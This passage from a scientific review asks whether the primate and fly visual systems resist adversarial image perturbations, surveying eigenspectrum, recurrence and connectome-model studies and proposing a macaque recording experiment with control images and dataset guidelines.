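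The spectrum is also in dispute. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) uses better statistical methods for noisy recordings and finds that two exponents describe mouse V1 better than one, with the later components falling off faster than 1/n. This faster decay allows a smoother response, but it undermines the idea that the cortex is exactly at the limit.

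*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) estimates an eigenspectrum exponent close to 1 in macaques, from only 166 neurons. Networks made more robust had higher exponents than standard ones, but still well below 1. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* describes a scale-free pattern in people.

*On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a 1/n spectrum can make a network robust. The researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with a penalty when the variance of a layer's components departed from 1/n. A network with one hidden layer became significantly more robust without training on adversarial images. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, imposing the spectrum on the last layer alone had no effect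 on robustness, but imposing it on all three helped. When they flattened the middle layer's spectrum, imposing 1/n on the last layer did not restore robustness.

They also trained networks with a direct penalty on the gradient of the error with respect to the image. These were more robust than the 1/n networks, and their spectra did not follow 1/n. A 1/n spectrum can therefore help, but it is neither necessary for robustness nor always sufficient.

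Smoothness may not even be necessary for reading the code accurately. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, calculate how precisely an ideal decoder could recover θ from the population described above. The Fisher information, which sets the limit on precision, is

I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁²S)

where σ₀ is the noise in each neuron and σ₁ is the noise in the stimulus itself. As S grows without limit, I approaches 1/σ₁², so the decoder loses nothing when the response stops being smooth. It can concentrate on the coarse components, which remain reliable. Tatsukawa and Teramae propose that the brain stays near the limit to save energy, because a slower fall in variance requires more neural activity.

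The calculation covers random noise, not an attack, and real brain areas may be poor decoders. But it suggests that damping could also occur after V1. Fine components in V1 might react strongly to a perturbation, and later areas might not respond to those components.

### Correction later in the response

Visual areas also send signals back to earlier areas, and neurons within an area influence one another. These recurrent connections could correct an early error. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* proposes a version in which the network estimates which features are present, reconstructs the image from them, and revises the estimate to reduce the difference between the reconstruction and the input. A perturbation that the network's features cannot reproduce would remain in that difference and have less influence on the final estimate.

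The paper's argument for this mechanism in people relies on experiments in which adversarial perturbations affected choices about images shown very briefly, when there was probably little time for recurrent processing. The results described earlier support it less well. Longer viewing did not fully remove the effects that Elsayed's group and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found in people, and Yuan's group saw no consistent sign in monkeys of an early effect that later disappeared. The monkey result is the only direct evidence from neurons, and it concerns a few kinds of face images.

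Models give mixed results too. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, tested RAFT, a network that estimates motion by repeatedly refining its answer. Twelve rounds of refinement made it more robust than six did against white-box attacks, but not against perturbations transferred from other networks or an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. When they retrained RAFT on images as coarse as a fly's, more rounds had little or inconsistent effect. As with the retinal grid, the refinement may have made harmful perturbations harder to find without removing them.

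### Flies, mice and hearing

The same study focuses on FlyNet, a model of the fruit fly's visual system built from the wiring diagram of a fly's brain. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections but only 734 adjustable numbers, which its makers set by training it to detect motion. Garcia-Duran and colleagues added a decoder that judges whether an approaching object will hit the fly, then searched for surface textures that would make the decoder miss a collision.

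FlyNet's accuracy held up well under flicker, noise and fog but fell sharply with the optimised textures. Two comparison networks without the fly's detailed wiring were more robust to every kind of adversarial attack. They also had far more adjustable parameters, so the difference in wiring may not explain their greater robustness. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that brain-like wiring is enough to make a network robust.

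The researchers also traced the failure to a particular computation. Flies appear to detect motion by comparing the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. For an inner point i, an outer point j and a delay τ, the average over time and pairs of points is

g(τ) = ⟨Cᵢ(t − τ) × Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) × Cᵢ(t)⟩

where C is the brightness relative to the average. A positive value indicates that the object is expanding, as it does when it approaches. The adversarial textures made the value negative. So does the reverse-phi illusion, in which a moving pattern switches between light and dark from one frame to the next and appears to move backwards to flies, macaques and people.

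When Garcia-Duran and colleagues optimised a texture only to lower g, without using the network, the estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. Textures that raised g kept it above 0.8. Equally unusual textures restored the correct answer, so unfamiliarity does not explain the failure.

Real flies turn the wrong way when they see reverse-phi, so this weakness exists in the animal and nothing later in its visual system fully corrects it. Nobody has yet shown flies the adversarial textures while recording from their neurons or watching whether they escape. FlyNet lacks the cells that detect approaching objects, and those cells might reduce the effect.

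The large recordings from mouse visual cortex do not appear to include any responses to photographs with small adversarial changes, although mice would suit the experiment because researchers can record many of their neurons at once. A result in mice might not carry over to primates, however. Dapello and colleagues point out that mice see much less fine detail, so their eyes would remove more of a faint perturbation before it reached the retina's neurons.

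Engineers can also alter a sound slightly so that speech-recognition software transcribes words that people do not hear in it. The inner ear might damp some of these changes, because a loud sound masks fainter ones of similar frequency. There seem to be no recordings of auditory neurons responding to such sounds, though a thorough search of the hearing literature might find some.

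## What data would show that adversarial images are represented differently?

Mineault and colleagues want recordings of how adversarial images, as opposed to clean ones, affect representations at different levels of the visual system. Such recordings could distinguish between the explanations discussed so far, but only if researchers specify in advance which changes in activity would be surprising, and relative to what baseline, because almost any change to a picture slightly alters some neuron's firing.

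### Four meanings of "differently"

The vector Δ lists how much perturbing a clean image changes the average response at each of n recording sites in one brain area. Each change is divided by that site's standard deviation across clean images.

The simplest claim is that an adversarial perturbation moves the population's activity further than other image changes of the same size do. The normalised displacement D measures this:

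D² = (Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²) / n

D is the typical change in response per site, in standard deviations. Two unrelated photographs give a D of about 1.4 (√2), a useful reference value. Guo and colleagues plotted a similar reference, the average difference between responses to two random images.

Noise inflates D, just as it inflates the measured sensitivity of a single site. To avoid this, the experimenter can split the presentations into two halves, compute Δ for each half, and multiply each site's two values instead of squaring one. If the noise is independent between the halves, its contribution to the product averages to zero.

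A perturbation may also push activity in directions that clean images rarely use. To test this, the experimenter finds the principal components that hold, say, 90% of the variance in responses to clean images, then calculates the share of Δ that lies within them:

share = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where P keeps only the part of Δ along those components. Suppose 20 components are enough for 100 sites. The difference between two clean images has a share of about 90%, and a change in a random direction has a share of about 20%.

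This measure also needs the split-half correction. If noise contributes as much to ‖Δ‖² as the real change does, and is spread evenly over all directions, the share for a perfectly natural change falls from 90% to 55%. Real noise is less evenly spread. Papale and colleagues found that shared fluctuations in macaque visual cortex are strongest between neurons with similar tuning, so noise is probably concentrated in the same directions as responses to clean images, and the experimenter has to measure its effect.

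Some evidence hints that neuron-targeted images produce unusual activity. Gaziv and colleagues write that their perturbations drove IT to "rarely observed population activity states". Yuan and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of face-patch responses to noise patterns altered to look like faces. Most of the patterns blended with a real face fell among the clean human faces, while those optimised on the neuron model formed a separate cluster nearby. Such maps distort distances, so the share would be a better test.

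A third possibility is that the perturbation moves neural activity in a direction that matters for recognising the object. To test this, the experimenter trains a linear decoder on responses to clean images of, for example, dogs and cats, and scales its output so that the average dog image scores 0 and the average cat image scores 1. The shift is the change in this score when a dog image is perturbed.

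A large displacement can produce a small shift. Suppose 100 sites each change by 0.5 standard deviations, so that Δ has a length of 5, and the average responses to dogs and cats are 4 units apart. The typical shift is about 0.13 if Δ points in a random direction, but 1.25 if it points straight from the dog average to the cat average, which is enough to move an average dog response past the average cat response.

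Finally, the time course of the response may differ. The experimenter can calculate the displacement and the decoder shift in successive windows of 10 milliseconds. *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) used such windows to compare two groups of unperturbed pictures. Monkeys recognised both groups well, but the classifier AlexNet failed on one of them. A decoder was applied to IT activity one window at a time. It first matched the monkeys' accuracy at a median of 145 milliseconds after the picture appeared for the group AlexNet got wrong, compared with 115 milliseconds for the other group. The neurons began to respond at the same time in both cases, so the delay arose later in processing.

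Decoders trained on activity from about 100 to 130 milliseconds did not work on later activity in that study, so each time window needs its own decoder. Short windows are also noisy because they contain few spikes. Detecting the same change in a site's firing rate takes ten times as many presentations with a 10-millisecond window as with a 100-millisecond one.

All four measures use average responses, but an animal has to act on single ones. A displacement that is clear in the average of 40 presentations may be lost in the noise of one. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the responses to clean and perturbed pictures overlap in artificial networks with added noise. The researchers trained a classifier to tell a network's responses to a clean picture from its responses to perturbed versions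 of the same picture, and scaled the error so that 0 means complete separation and 1 means complete overlap. The same test would work on single presentations in a brain, although 40 presentations of each version would give the classifier little training data.

### Comparison images

A displacement or shift means little without a comparison. Each of the following images rules out a different explanation for a strong response.

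| Comparison image | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The clean image again, analysed as a separate set | Noise in the recording |
| Random noise of the same size | The neurons respond to any change in the picture |
| The same perturbation upside down | Only the pattern's contrast and fineness matter, not where its parts fall |
| The same perturbation on another image | The pattern drives the neurons whatever picture lies behind it |
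| A natural change with the same displacement | The activity looks unusual only because it changed a lot |
| A perturbation aimed at an image classifier | Any optimised pattern would have worked |

The control noise should match the adversarial perturbation in both magnitude and fineness of detail. Shuffling the pixels of a smooth perturbation turns it into fine grain, much of which the eye blurs away, so the original would change neural responses more than the shuffled version even if its exact pattern did not matter. Phase scrambling, which randomly shifts only the positions of the perturbation's light and dark waves, preserves its mix of coarse and fine detail.

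Turning a perturbation upside down causes a similar problem, because some pixel values would go beyond black or white and have to be cut off. In the experiment by Yuan's group, this affected 0.3% to 5% of the values and made the flipped perturbations slightly smaller than intended. The experimenter can correct this by rescaling them afterwards.

The natural change is the hardest to prepare. Two unrelated photographs usually differ too much, so the experimenter would have to take one photograph and move the object, turn it or dim the light by increasing amounts. The experimenter can use an encoding model to estimate which version displaces the neural response as far as the perturbation does, then check the estimate against the recordings. If the two displacements are equal in size but much less of the adversarial one lies in the main dimensions, the neurons represent the adversarial image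 in an unusual way.

### A feasible experiment

Separate studies have already shown that most parts of the experiment are possible. Papale's group recorded from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques that only had to look at the pictures. Kar's group recorded from V4 and IT while two macaques identified objects. *Letting the neural code speak* fits encoding models to V1 and V4 neurons, using a robustified network for V4, so attacks on these earlier areas need no new kind of model.

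The pictures need to cover the part of the visual field that the recorded neurons respond to. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* describes V1 neurons that respond to points 2 to 3 degrees from the centre of gaze and V4 neurons that respond to points 8 to 12 degrees away. A centred picture 8 degrees wide extends only 4 degrees from the centre, so it would not reach the area those V4 neurons respond to. The experimenter would have to implant the V4 arrays where neurons respond to the centre of gaze, or use larger pictures.

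The experiment starts with 40 photographs, ten from each of four categories, and uses perturbations of ε = 2.5 and 10. Some attacks increase the total displacement in one brain area. Another pushes the IT decoder towards a chosen wrong category. Both are needed because a perturbation that maximises the total displacement could miss the decoder's direction by chance. The classifier attack targets the same wrong category with a robustified classifier, which the existing recordings did not use.

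| Version of each photograph | Number |
|---|---|
| Clean, as two separate sets | 2 |
| Natural changes, one matched to each size | 2 |
| Attacks on the total response of V1, V4 or IT, at two sizes | 6 |
| Attack on the IT decoder, at two sizes | 2 |
| The decoder attack upside down or on another photograph, at two sizes | 4 |
| Attack on an image classifier, at two sizes | 2 |
| Noise, at two sizes | 2 |
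| Total | 20 |

With 40 presentations of each version, the test needs

40 photographs × 20 versions × 40 presentations = 32,000 presentations

At 0.3 seconds each, this takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. By the Poisson formula used earlier, the smallest detectable change at the example site, which fires 20 spikes per presentation, would be 2.8 spikes for a single photograph. Averaged over all 40, it would be about 0.44 spikes, or 0.07 standard deviations, if the model predicts the direction correctly. In a 10-millisecond window, the smallest detectable average change rises from about 4 spikes per second to 14. These figures don't account for differences in the effect between photographs, so the real limits would be somewhat higher.

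Fitting the models requires far more recording than the test does. One day with 20,000 presentations of clean images would be enough for a first fit. Five more days of the closed loop, using photographs not in the test, would add 100,000 presentations.

The monkey's task can follow the design from Kar's group. A picture appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 100, and the monkey then looks at one of two objects to report what it saw. In half of the trials with altered pictures, the wrong option is the category the attack targeted, and in the other half it is a different wrong category. If errors rise only when the targeted category is available, the perturbation has biased the monkey towards that category. If errors rise equally in both halves, it has probably just made the picture harder to recognise.

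Five altered versions at ε = 10 would be enough for the task: the decoder attack, its upside-down copy, the attack on all of IT, the classifier attack and the noise. This gives

40 photographs × 5 versions × 8 repeats = 1,600 trials

or 160 for each version and type of wrong option, slightly more than the 140 needed to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 15%. To keep the monkey from treating altered pictures as a separate problem, they should make up no more than about a fifth of the trials. That raises the total to 8,000 trials, or about 11 days at the 760 trials a day that the monkeys in the sorting experiment averaged.

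The 32,000 presentations without a task can fit into the same 11 days, at about 15 minutes a day. Each altered picture would then appear three or four times every day, which would show whether an electrode had started to pick up different neurons. Kar and colleagues found the same delay for difficult pictures when the monkeys only watched, so data recorded with and without a task should be comparable.

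The experiment takes 17 recording days per animal. The arrays used by Kar's group worked for six to eight months in each hemisphere, so time should not be the main obstacle. It would need at least two animals, and preferably more, because most of the evidence on single sites at fixed ε comes from one animal.

### What each account predicts

The table gives the results that four accounts of robustness predict. "Noise level" is the displacement that random noise of the same size produces.

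| Account | From V1 to IT | IT over time | IT decoder | Monkey's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped early | Displacement shrinks towards noise level | Near noise level throughout | No shift | Correct |
| Corrected late | Displacement reaches IT | High at about 100 ms, near noise level after 150 ms | Shifts, then returns | Mostly correct |
| Absorbed by the population code | Displacement reaches IT | High throughout | Little shift, even when attacked directly | Correct |
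| Not resisted | Displacement reaches IT or grows | High throughout | Lasting shift | The intended wrong object |

Testing early damping requires attacks on V1, because a perturbation aimed at IT may disturb V1 no more than noise does, leaving no distinct disturbance to track into later areas. An attack on V1 should disturb it strongly, and the recordings would then show how much of that disturbance reaches V4 and IT.

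The results may not match any single row. Guo and colleagues have already ruled out complete early damping at the sites they tested, so the remaining question there is how much of the disturbance disappears. If the IT decoder's output stays shifted but the monkey still chooses correctly, that would suggest that an area after IT corrects the error, or that the monkey's brain reads IT differently from the decoder.

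Robust artificial networks do not match the first row either. Dapello, Feather and colleagues took 100 photographs, made 50 perturbed versions of each, and measured how widely the responses to these versions spread in each layer. The spread stayed roughly constant from layer to layer in an adversarially trained network but grew in a standard one. It also grew in a network with a noisy simulated V1, but there the noise had already spread out the responses to the clean photograph, so small perturbations did not push responses beyond their usual range. Speech-recognition networks with added noise behaved similarly. A displacement that grows on its way to IT would therefore prove that the brain is vulnerable only if it also exceeded the spread caused by noise.

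A second experiment could test late correction in people without surgery. A mask, which is a pattern of random shapes, interrupts later processing if it replaces the picture soon after the picture appears. If late correction occurs, an early mask should cause more errors on adversarial images than on equally noisy ones. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports a similar EEG experiment with unperturbed images, in which 31 people saw 24 objects followed by an early or a late mask. The researchers could identify the objects in the EEG signal from about 70 milliseconds onwards. Decoding peaked at 110 milliseconds with the early mask and at 180 with the late one. This difference was not statistically significant, so a 30-millisecond delay like the one in monkey IT could be hard to detect with EEG.

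### Ways to get the wrong answer

Choosing images by their measured responses exaggerates their effect, just as picking the best of many perturbations does, and this includes the natural changes used for comparison. If noise accounts for half of the variance among measured displacements, a natural change that measures 0.4 above the average will be only about 0.2 above it when shown again. The adversarial image would then seem to have the larger effect, although the two were supposed to match. To deal with a similar problem when measuring how selective each site was, Kar's group picked the best and worst pictures with one set of trials and measured the difference between them with another.

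Decoders can fail on any unfamiliar kind of image, as they did on the degraded monkey faces in the experiment by Yuan's group. The group trained 500 decoders for each session, half of them with curved boundaries, but this did not help because all were trained on the same clean pictures. A better approach is to include noisy pictures in the training set and let the decoder output "neither" when a response lies far from all the examples. The experimenter should also report the decoder's errors on every control image before interpreting its errors on adversarial ones.

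If an attack doesn't try to change the late IT response, the disturbance could fade by then, which would look exactly like late correction. In the study by Kar's group, feedforward networks predicted about 50% of the variance in the first part of the IT response but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds, so an attack on such a model mainly targets the early response. To avoid this problem, the experimenter should fit the early and late responses separately and attack both. Very deep networks and networks with recurrent connections predicted the late responses better, so they would make better base networks for modeling them.

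The behavioural results also depend on the options the monkey is given, as Dujmović and colleagues showed for people. Familiarity is another risk, since the monkey sees every photograph hundreds of times, so its choices on the first few days are the most informative.

A strong effect proves that a site is sensitive, but a null result may only mean that the attack was weak. Recording more data does not always solve this. In simulations by Mineault's group, a model whose core lacked some of the features that drive a neuron levelled off below perfect accuracy, however much data the researchers used to fit the readout.

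A null result is more useful if the experimenter also runs the whole procedure on an artificial network in place of the animal, with the same number of images and the same amount of noise, because the true worst case is easier to find in a network. Suppose the procedure produces 40% of the worst-case change there. If the recordings then rule out an average change of more than 0.07 standard deviations at a real site, the site's worst case is probably below about 0.18 standard deviations (0.07 / 0.4). This assumes that the model matches the brain as well as it matches the artificial network, which is optimistic, so 0.18 is best read as the lowest limit the data could support.

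### What a shareable dataset should contain

The recordings by Papale's group are a good model for the format. Papale and colleagues shared them as the *THINGS Ventral stream Spiking Dataset* (TVSD), which contains:

- the raw signals, divided by day and into blocks of about 20 minutes
- a table of the picture shown in each trial, its position in the sequence and the day
- the response of every electrode in every trial over time
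- the signal quality and response delay of each electrode on each day
- the separate responses to each repeat of the test pictures
- the code for turning the raw signals into these responses

The archive, *TVSD* (2024), takes up 3.2 TiB and has a licence that lets anyone reuse the data with credit.

TVSD does not include the images, which users download from another site. This works for ordinary photographs, but resizing or compressing an adversarial image can destroy the perturbation. An adversarial dataset should therefore include the exact pixel values sent to the screen, the clean image, the size of the perturbation after rounding, and the screen's measured light output.

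The data should also include every version of the encoding model used in an attack, the target and settings of each search, and the predicted responses. Other researchers could then check whether a weak effect came from a poor prediction or an unsuccessful search. They could also attack the same model with a better method, although testing the new images would require another animal.

The trial table in TVSD lists only correctly completed trials, but an experiment on whether monkeys are fooled has to keep the wrong choices too, along with reaction times and eye positions. It should also keep the perturbations that had no effect, because a dataset of only successful attacks would make the neurons look more sensitive than they are. The researchers should mark which trials they used to choose sites and images, and hold back the responses to some perturbed photographs so that others can test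 new encoding models on them.
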